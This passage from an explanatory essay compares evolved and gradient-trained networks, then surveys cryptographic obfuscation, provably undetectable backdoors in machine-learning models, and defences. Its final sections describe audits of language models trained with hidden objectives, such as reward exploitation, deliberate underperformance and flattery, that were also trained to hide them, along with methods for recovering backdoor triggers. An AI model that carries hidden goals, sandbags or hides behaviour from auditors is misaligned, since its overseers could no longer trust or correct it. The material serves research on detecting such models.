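Evolution can go wrong in a similar way when it has a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, re-evolved six Picbreeder images with the same evolutionary algorithm, but this time a program selected the networks whose images most resembled the target. Each run had 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

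For the simplest target, 14 of 20 runs succeeded, but their networks averaged 23.4 connections, compared with 5 in the original. For a crescent, 11 runs succeeded, with networks averaging 26.4 connections, compared with 7. One run found an eye, and none found the skull, although Picbreeder's users had needed only 74 generations of 15 images. Woolley and Stanley think this happened because an image's ancestors often look nothing like it, so a program that rewards resemblance discards them and instead rewards small patches that each make the picture a little more accurate.

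The networks' larger size suggests fracture but doesn't demonstrate it, since Woolley and Stanley did no weight sweeps. The successful runs were also hundreds of times longer than the originals, which gave the networks more time to accumulate connections. Still, the experiment is good evidence that mutation and selection don't guarantee a tidy network. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

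Picbreeder also differs from natural selection because its users chose images by taste. They adopted symmetry early, between generations 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, and later images inherited it. Each round showed them altered versions of the image they had chosen, so if small changes to a network ruined its image, they had few good options. They may therefore have been selecting for networks that were easy to modify, although they never looked inside one.

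The trained network was trained on only one picture, so representing the picture's two halves together had no advantage. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then a great many, to see whether it begins to use a single representation of symmetry. The skull example shows that very different internal arrangements can produce identical behaviour, but until someone runs this experiment, it is unclear which arrangement a network trained on varied data will have.

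Their evidence from large models has a similar problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one mechanism that it failed to apply to animals. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might still be fractured, since the network trained to draw the skull was fractured even though its output was perfect. If so, tests of behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is fractured.

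### Picbreeder with AI agents

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. The models viewed images from a shared archive, chose which ones to develop, bred them for 20 generations and published the results. A typical experiment produced 2,000 images.

One run produced a skull, and Earle and colleagues repeated the weight sweeps on its network. They added values between −1 and 1 to each weight and displayed the sweeps that changed the image most. The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the altered images still looked like skulls. No weight had an effect as clear as opening a mouth or closing an eye. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) therefore describes the network as less fractured than the gradient-trained skull network but less cleanly organised than the one people evolved.

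That ranking rests on one new network, which produced a different and cruder skull. Earle and colleagues did not report a gradient-trained copy of it, so the smoothness might come from the picture. They also acknowledge that their network's structure evolved, while the trained network had a fixed layout. The replay is therefore tentative evidence that smooth changes don't require human taste, but it cannot separate the effect of open-ended search from the effects of the other differences.

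The search was also not fully open-ended. The agents had instructions to evolve images resembling familiar objects, although Sakana AI describes the search as having no target image or explicit definition of progress. The agents tended to return to the same images and to make smaller leaps than people had. Giving them up to 1,000 different personalities made the archive more varied, but also filled 10 to 20% of it with noisy patterns.

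A better test would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could sweep the weights of the simple networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved towards fixed targets, and compare these networks with gradient-trained ones that draw the same images. They could also try using gradient descent in an open-ended search, though Kumar and colleagues say nobody has yet established a method for this.

### Where natural selection and gradient descent differ

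Natural selection and gradient descent both keep changes that improve performance, but they differ in ways that could affect how separable the parts they produce are.

| | Natural selection | Ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Information about which change will help | None before the change occurs | A slope for every weight |
| What carries over to the next step | A varied population | Usually one set of weights |
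| Recombination | Common, through sex and other exchange of genes | None |
| Size | Grows and shrinks over time, often by copying genes | Usually fixed from the start |
| Goal | Changes with the environment | Usually fixed within a stage of training |
| Noise | Random mutation, and luck in survival and reproduction | Random starting weights and random choice of examples |

The most important difference is probably that gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, while evolution relies on random mutation. If a mutation improves one function but damages five others, selection will usually remove it, so organisms have an advantage when a change to one part leaves the rest alone. Gradient descent can improve the first function and adjust the weights behind the other five in the same step. It therefore has less need to keep functions apart, and can use dense connections that random mutation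 would struggle to improve.

Recombination within a population may also push evolution towards separable parts. In a sexual species, a gene has to work with different combinations of other genes in each generation, so genes that depend on one exact combination tend to do badly. Geoffrey Hinton used this idea to explain dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so that the others can't rely on them. But dropout doesn't necessarily make a network easier to read, because a network can also cope with missing neurons by storing the same information in several places, which would make it more fractured.

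Growth from a small genome encourages reuse. A human genome is far too short to list every connection in the brain, so development must apply the same instructions many times. This helps explain why both sides of the body are so alike, and why the fly's visual system consists of repeated columns. Picbreeder networks reuse their parts in a similar way, because each one applies the same calculation at every point in an image. Ordinary networks also have some built-in reuse. Many image classifiers apply the same weights to every part of a picture, and language models apply the same weights to every word. But nothing forces a network to use the same mechanism every time it adds numbers.

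The goals of training are harder to compare with those of evolution. A language model has to handle arithmetic, grammar and many other tasks, but training usually mixes them together, so the model never has to readapt after a switch as Kashtan and Alon's circuits did. It is more like a genome that must produce different patterns in different conditions. If that requirement is enough to produce modules, large models may develop some even when their goals stay fixed and connections aren't penalized.

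Noise in evolution is mostly random change to the organism, while noise in training comes largely from which examples the program happens to use. The form of the change may also matter, because gradient descent adds an amount to each weight, much like the mutations that failed to produce modules in the simulations. But those mutations were random and gradient steps are not, so the result may not apply to gradient descent.

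### Whether brains or networks are easier to read

Some people who have studied the brain think it is more legible than a trained network. The brain has regions with particular jobs, such as the substantia nigra, which is important for movement, and these regions are in roughly the same places in different people and even different species. Most long-distance connections form before birth and change little afterwards. A person who loses a patch of cortex in a stroke may recover some function, but mainly because nearby tissue takes over.

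A trained network has no comparable map. Within a layer of ordinary neurons, the order is arbitrary. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after the layer, and φ is the simple function that each neuron applies, then

W₂ φ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) φ(PW₁x)

for any reordering P of the neurons. Two networks can therefore do exactly the same computation with every neuron in a different position. Long connections also cost no more than short ones, so nothing encourages related neurons to sit together. A function can form almost anywhere, or in several places, and may turn up somewhere else if someone trains the network again.

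Defenders of networks reply that a system with fixed wiring can still change its function. Most artificial networks also keep the same connections throughout training, and changing only the strengths of those connections is enough to produce very different behaviour. Some argue that intelligent animals rely especially on flexible tissue such as the cortex, where the boundaries between functions are less clear. Others think the cortex is much less flexible than that, because its neurons can make new connections only with nearby neurons.

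The two sides are partly talking about different things. Researchers can more easily find where something happens in a brain than in an artificial network, but knowing the location does not explain the computation, as Brown's story about the video card shows. They can more easily investigate how something happens in an artificial network, because they have complete access to it.

Designers could also give networks some of the brain's fixed organisation, for example by building them from separate parts joined by narrow channels. Some large language models already send each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Kumar and colleagues think this might reduce entanglement but could also worsen fracture, because each expert may have to learn the same principle separately.

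## What it means for a program to be obfuscated

Obfuscation is deliberate, whereas nobody set out to make Thompson's chip or the gradient-trained skull network hard to read. Programmers have long scrambled code to protect trade secrets or conceal malware, and analysts regularly unscramble it. For about 25 years, cryptographers have tried to obfuscate programs in ways they can prove secure. Only this cryptographic kind of obfuscation supports the pessimistic comparison with trained networks, and its security depends on a hardness assumption, a conjecture that no feasible computation can solve a particular mathematical problem.

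### Everyday obfuscation and AI

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) shows how ordinary obfuscation tools change bubble sort, a short procedure that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. The original has two nested loops around one comparison. Control-flow flattening cuts it into pieces and puts them in a single loop, where a variable holding a number such as 1516223301 determines which piece runs next. Other steps replace simple instructions with longer equivalents and add bogus branches. Many tools also replace meaningful names with meaningless ones.

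The scrambled code still sorts the list, and an analyst can unscramble it by removing the bogus branches, simplifying the instructions and following the pieces in order, with each step making the next one easier. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues) notes that tools that scramble code this way carry no formal guarantee and that people have always broken them eventually. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) describes a 2021 contest for obfuscation methods without security proofs, in which attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

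AI systems now do much of this work, and misleading names can hurt their performance more than tangled logic does. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), renaming cut a model's score on one benchmark from 76% to 40%, while control-flow flattening cut it only to 73%. On a second benchmark, however, useless extra code lowered the score most. Adjusting the model's attention brought its score on the renamed programs back up to 78%, so those programs were still understandable.

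*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could recognise them from its training data. They also built 44 protections, including code that stays encrypted until it runs and checks that detect an analyst's tools. AI agents received the compiled programs without the source code, usually with supporting material such as a game's manual or samples of network traffic. The agents had to complete six tasks on each program, such as decoding files in an unknown format.

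The protections cut the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 to 0.32. The newer GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, though each point cost 1.5 times as much. These averages exclude runs in which a model refused the task, as GPT-6 Astra often did. In a separate evaluation without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88.0% of attempts. At least one of four attempts succeeded for 99.2% of the program versions, though an analyst would still have to work out which attempt was right.

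Everyday protections therefore add work to analysis but leave it feasible, and a better analyst needs less effort. In this respect they resemble kludges more than cryptographic obfuscation.

### The ideal and why no method can always reach it

Ideally, scrambled code would reveal no more than running the program would. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this the "virtual black box" property. Suppose an analyst A reads the scrambled code O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about the program P. There must then be a simulator S, which can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs, that says yes about equally often:

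Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] ≈ Pr[S(queries to P) = yes].

Both A and S must run in a feasible amount of time. The goal looked plausible because code is generally so hard to analyse. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". But they proved, in work first published in 2001, that no method can achieve the goal for every program.

Their proof uses two long random strings, α and β, and three programs:

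- C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- Z always outputs 0.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An analyst with scrambled copies of C and D can feed C's code to D without understanding either program, and D will output 1. If the first program had been Z instead, D would almost certainly have output 0, so the analyst can tell whether it was C or Z.

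Someone who can only submit inputs cannot do this. They have no code for C to give to D, and writing a substitute would require guessing α and β. C itself would return only zeros unless they guessed α. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that submitting inputs does not, however well the obfuscator works, because another program can run the code.

Barak and colleagues prove the result for a single program by combining C and D into one, with an extra input that selects between them. Circuits need another technique because their inputs have a fixed length and the scrambled code may be too long to fit. They also constructed programs whose source code anyone can fully recover from any working version, even though submitting inputs reveals essentially nothing about the code.

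Barak and colleagues acknowledge that these programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that every program leaks. But under widely believed assumptions, the problem arises even for programs as simple as circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. These gates closely resemble artificial neurons.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

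Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It concerns programs that do the same thing in different ways. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy always give the same answer. If someone obfuscates one of two such programs, and the two are the same size, nobody should be able to tell which one they started with. For every feasible test T and every such pair C₀ and C₁,

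| Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1] | ≤ ε.

The gap ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c as the designer raises a security setting, λ.

Under this definition, an obfuscated program can still be readable. Expanding both formulas above and collecting terms gives 4xy, so an obfuscator for formulas could publish that expanded version, which anyone could read without learning which formula it came from. For larger programs, such a standard form can be far too long to write down, so Jain and colleagues describe iO as producing a substitute for it. No feasible test can distinguish the substitutes for two equivalent programs of the same size.

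The guarantee is still strong. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation. Suppose a program reveals a secret that an equivalent program of similar size hides. If both are padded to the same length and then obfuscated, an observer cannot tell the results apart. The obfuscated version of the first program must therefore hide the secret too, since otherwise the observer could tell them apart by finding the secret in only one.

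The first general candidate appeared in 2013. Attackers broke many of the early schemes or the assumptions behind them, and often broke the repaired versions too. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from four established assumptions, which they later reduced to three. The first is that nobody can feasibly solve a large system of linear equations when a small fraction of the answers contain random errors. The second is that a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The third is that a problem about exponents is hard to solve in certain algebraic groups, usually built from elliptic curves.

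Cryptographers had used all three for other purposes before this construction. The obfuscated program works like a compressed store of single-use programs. Given an input, it unpacks a scrambled program that is valid only for that input, then runs it.

### A program with a secret password

Suppose Z always outputs 0, as before, while P outputs 1 for one secret password and 0 for everything else. The obvious way to write P puts the password in the code. A common precaution is to store only a scrambled value, y = G(password), and have P check whether its input x satisfies G(x) = y. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. A reader can't recover the password but can see that P is checking for something.

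Obfuscation can hide even that. The definition of iO doesn't apply to Z and P directly, because they disagree on one input, but a short argument closes the gap:

1. Replace y with a truly random string r of 2n bits. No feasible observer can notice, because outputs of G look random.
2. G has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs among 2²ⁿ strings, so the chance that r is one of them is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Almost certainly no input satisfies G(x) = r, and the program always outputs 0.
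3. The altered program now behaves exactly like Z. Once Z has been padded to the same size, iO makes the two indistinguishable.

The obfuscated P is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated Z. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) states a general version of this result, which combines iO with a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that never gives two inputs the same output.

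Trying passwords doesn't help either. If the password has 128 random bits, a machine testing a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have covered about a billionth of the possibilities.

This result is consistent with the impossibility proof, where C was also a password program, because the analyst there had D as well. D contained C's password and would test any program for it. An observer who has only the obfuscated P has no such tester.

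### What obfuscation cannot hide

Some functions are simple enough to reconstruct from their inputs and outputs. Take

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If f is a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant b, setting every input to zero gives b, and setting one input at a time to 1 gives that input's weight plus b. After n + 1 queries, anyone can write a plain program that computes f, however scrambled the original code is. Barak and colleagues point out that such functions are trivially obfuscatable, because the obfuscator can publish the program a learner would reconstruct from queries. That program satisfies even the strictest definition of obfuscation, although it hides nothing about the function.

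The observer may still not know how the original code computed f. That matters for mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain the network itself, not just replace it with a clearer one. But a complete, readable substitute is enough to answer any question about behaviour.

Most programs cannot be reconstructed exactly this way. Someone who queries P will see only zeros and will probably conclude that it always outputs 0, which is right for every input but one. Obfuscation is most useful for hiding exceptions like this, including a backdoor in a model. It cannot hide what a network does on ordinary inputs that researchers can try.

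### Why effort does not accumulate

Thompson and Layzell's logic diagram did not explain how their chip measured time, but it helped them decide what to test next. An analyst of an obfuscated P gets no such partial help. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the analyst receives an obfuscated P or an obfuscated Z. Guessing would be right half the time. A feasible method that was reliably right 51% of the time, however high the designer set λ, would break the scheme. The definition therefore rules out small clues as well as complete solutions, and even after a year of feasible work, the analyst should do little better than guess.

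The protection is all or nothing only for observers with limited computing time, since anyone with unlimited time could run the program on every input. It also depends on the assumptions and can disappear all at once if one of them fails. Jain and colleagues note that a large enough quantum computer would break their scheme in a feasible amount of time.

"Provably secure" obfuscation is secure if certain problems are as hard as they seem, but well-studied cryptography can turn out to be weaker than people thought. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the discovery bears on obfuscation.

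### What obfuscation costs

If obfuscation always made programs enormous, a network of ordinary size could not contain an obfuscated program of any complexity. The proved minimum is much smaller than that. Lu, Mazor and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, measure the size s of a circuit by its number of logic gates. They prove that an efficient iO method for all circuits with several outputs must sometimes add at least on the order of

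s / log s

gates. The proof assumes that a large class of search problems, known as NP, has no efficient general solution. If those problems were easy, an obfuscator could find the smallest equivalent circuit and publish it, with no overhead at all. Whether a similar bound holds for circuits with a single output is an open question.

For a circuit with a billion gates, log₂ s is about 30, so s / log s is about 33 million, or 3% of the original size. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so this figure only indicates scale, but the share falls as circuits grow. Many trained networks have more spare capacity than that. For example, the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discuss could do without most of their weights. The bound also applies to methods that must work on every circuit, so hiding one particular function might take less spare capacity.

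Known methods add far more overhead. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that one early line of schemes turned a program of size s into one whose size grew as s¹⁰·⁹², later improved to s⁵. Ignoring constant factors, even s⁵ would turn 1,000 gates into 10¹⁵. Lu and colleagues cite a later technique that reduces the length to 2s plus a term that depends on the length of the input but not on the size of the program. That term can be huge, and even a compact program can take very long to run.

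Running time is the main obstacle today. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that programs obfuscated by the most conservative methods would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a newer method that replaces a computation-heavy step that earlier schemes repeat for each bit of input. This method needs much less computation but is still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. The 2026 goals in *Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for making iO practical, include obfuscation for at least 64 bits, the length of eight characters of text.

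Canetti and colleagues propose a more efficient approach called local mixing, which repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. For a fixed number of wires and a fixed security setting, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only in proportion to the size of the original. Its security depends on a new conjecture about random circuits, and Buterin, in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), calls it "a wild and risky bet".

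Nobody knows the minimum overhead of secure obfuscation, which lies somewhere between the 3% that theory requires and the enormous overhead of the conservative methods. The overhead of current methods reflects what cryptographers know how to build and prove secure, and a program might need less. A network might therefore have room for an obfuscated program, but we don't know whether ordinary training could find one.

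## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of inspecting a model

A backdoored model can hide exceptional inputs, called triggers, much as an obfuscated program can hide a secret password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, nobody can feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor, even by reading every weight. However, the proof covers only a narrow kind of training, and a defender can do more than read weights.

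### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model to judge loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it kept back, but this test will almost never reveal a rare input on which the model misbehaves. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details.

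To define "undetectable", they compare two training procedures. Honest training produces a model h, and dishonest training produces a model h̃ along with the key. A coin toss decides which model a tester receives, and the tester must guess where it came from. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every feasible test T, the difference

| Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible, in the sense used for obfuscation. The backdoored model must therefore look like the product of honest training. An obfuscated program would not usually pass, because ordinary training doesn't produce anything that looks like one.

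An undetectable backdoor is possible for every training procedure if the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, assuming some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the backdoor's secret key, the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. That remains true if the tester also has the weights, although they might then be able to tell from the weights that a backdoor exists.

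With full access, the tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in this case only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Such a network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ φ(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training adjusts only the wᵢ. If φ is a cosine, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. A version for ReLU neurons assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data.

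Most networks are trained differently, with gradient descent changing every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their full-access result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

For the networks it covers, the theorem limits explanation as well as testing. An explanation that reliably showed whether tiny changes to an input could flip the answer would distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones, so nobody can feasibly produce such an explanation. The bank could instead demand proof that the company ran the agreed training on the agreed data. But the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would not help if the company had designed the training itself.

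### Judging one input at a time

The bank's problem is static detection, which means inspecting the model alone. ARC contrasts this with dynamic detection, which means judging a particular input as the model runs on it. In dynamic detection, the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker must supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, in which the defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. If the correct outputs change little between neighbouring inputs, averaging reduces accuracy only slightly and cancels any trigger that relies on a change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and the noise needed to counter that might make the model useless.

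*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies dynamic detection as a game involving a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given shape.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. The two functions must disagree on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
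4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other random inputs.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input, and wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger.

Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method wins almost every time, whatever the attacker does.

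The trigger must be random because otherwise the defender could not distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so even unlimited computing power would not help to tell the two cases apart.

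In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before chance picks the trigger. The original function then almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so f* must output 1 there. The defender can win by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1.

A real attacker would probably choose a convenient trigger, so this rule makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. ARC also uses the game as an analogy for a model that deliberately behaves well only during training, and such a model's triggers would not be random either.

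### What a defender with unlimited time can do

How well an unlimited defender can do depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for functions of one number that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. ARC says that for neural networks, d is similar to the number of adjustable parameters.

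Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. If d is 1,000 and the functions may disagree on one input in a million, their proof guarantees the defender at least a 98.5% chance. If they may disagree on one in a thousand, the best attack leaves every defender close to guessing. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class can label in any way and labels them at random. Since the other labels are no help in predicting the trigger's label, the defender can't tell that the attacker has changed it.

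When ε is small enough, the defender can win by distillation with majority voting. Distillation means training a new function on the answers of the one under suspicion. With the numbers above, the defender would:

1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and label them with the given function. The chance that they include any input on which f and f* disagree is at most 20%.
2. Learn a function from these examples and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the examples are clean, the prediction will usually match the original function.
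3. Repeat this with fresh examples many times, and reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the given function's answer.

Voting helps because, although a fifth of the samples may be contaminated, most will almost certainly be clean. The method reconstructs what a more ordinary function would have answered and looks for a disagreement, without ever identifying the backdoor inside the model. But the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so this version is impractical for large problems.

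### When the defender's time is limited

Some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a feasible algorithm can use labelled examples to find a function that is almost always right, whatever the distribution of inputs. If ε is small enough, using such an algorithm in the voting method makes the whole defence feasible, so efficiently learnable classes can also be efficiently defended.

A defender can sometimes succeed even when the functions can't feasibly be learned from examples. Consider a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Nobody could feasibly learn one from examples, but the attacker has no permitted f* to choose, so the defender can safely accept every function. The proof assumes that everyone has access to a shared random function, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that examples exist without one.

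General circuits are much harder to defend. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can choose two circuits that disagree only on the trigger, and no computationally feasible defender will do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily, because ε is tiny.

Unlike the theorem about static detection, this result holds even when the defender has the trigger. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the result is relevant to neural networks. But the attacker chooses the original circuit and obfuscates it as well as the backdoored one. A cautious buyer could refuse any obfuscated circuit, but this would not stop the backdoors in the static theorem, which are in models that look honestly trained.

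Small decision trees are an encouraging contrast. A decision tree checks the bits of an input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf k checks deep.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. Together, the two paths depend on at most k + k* bits, so at least a share 2^−(k + k*) of inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, and therefore

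2^−(k + k*) ≤ ε.

If ε is tiny, at least one leaf must be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a small tree, so the deep leaf is probably in the backdoored tree. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and ε below 10⁻¹⁰, a defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 17 or more wins at least 99% of the time. This check takes about as long as running the tree once, which is far less time than learning the tree would take.

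Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer. Like Thompson and Layzell's argument about long-term faults, it works without a complete explanation, and it shows that looking inside a model can be better than studying its behaviour. But a defender can miss a backdoor by checking each gate separately. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, although on random inputs every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate is in an unusual state when the trigger arrives. The trigger stands out only if the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, where the trigger activates a part that otherwise almost never switches on.

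### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, a user can pick a random number u and use

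x + y = (x + u) + (y − u),

with the program doing all three calculations. At least one will be wrong at most about 45% of the time, so the majority answer over many choices of u will almost certainly be right. The user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

A similar method works for models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To get an output for one input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. If an attacker has corrupted the model's outputs all around the original input, averaging over nearby points would fail, but the random inputs will mostly fall outside the corrupted region. The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the number of variables in each input, although small errors in the model's outputs can be amplified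 as that number grows.

The defender aims to get essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can produce an entire clean model. None of these methods requires the weights, so even a model that nobody can explain may be safe to use.

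However, the defender must know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns. Recognising photographs and continuing text don't fit any of them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on practical models.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The theorems about undetectability concern attackers who use cryptography. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in language models by ordinary training, which doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stay hidden. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded, and asked four teams to identify the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later exercise with models that deliberately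 did badly on tests, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify them.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours. The investigator could question a model at length and make ten guesses at its behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

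Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another AI model write the openings of many documents, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. In one set of models, features from sparse autoencoders raised the number of audits that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two tools that only prompted the model each led to 15 successes.

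Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The success rate averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

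Some failures were due to the investigator rather than the opacity of the models. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of pursuing those features. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so a better investigator might do more with the same evidence. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

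### Searching for triggers

Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, but a backdoor that needs a particular trigger gives an auditor less to notice. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* to test how well defenders could recover the triggers. The defenders had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

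The simplest method was to try many candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens (words or word fragments) and the real trigger by adding each to a set of prompts, then ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put it on the list, and an actual defender might not think to include it, especially if it was a long phrase or a topic.

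Methods that used gradients to search for effective prompts never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, other prompts that make the model misbehave. In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a different method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how strongly each candidate disrupted the link between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them.

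They found it easier to notice that something was wrong. Some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and accuracy on a truthfulness test shifted by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with matching clean models. But a defender without a clean model couldn't measure that shift.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce the examples that taught it the backdoor, then searches them for triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it relies on the model having memorised the backdoor examples.

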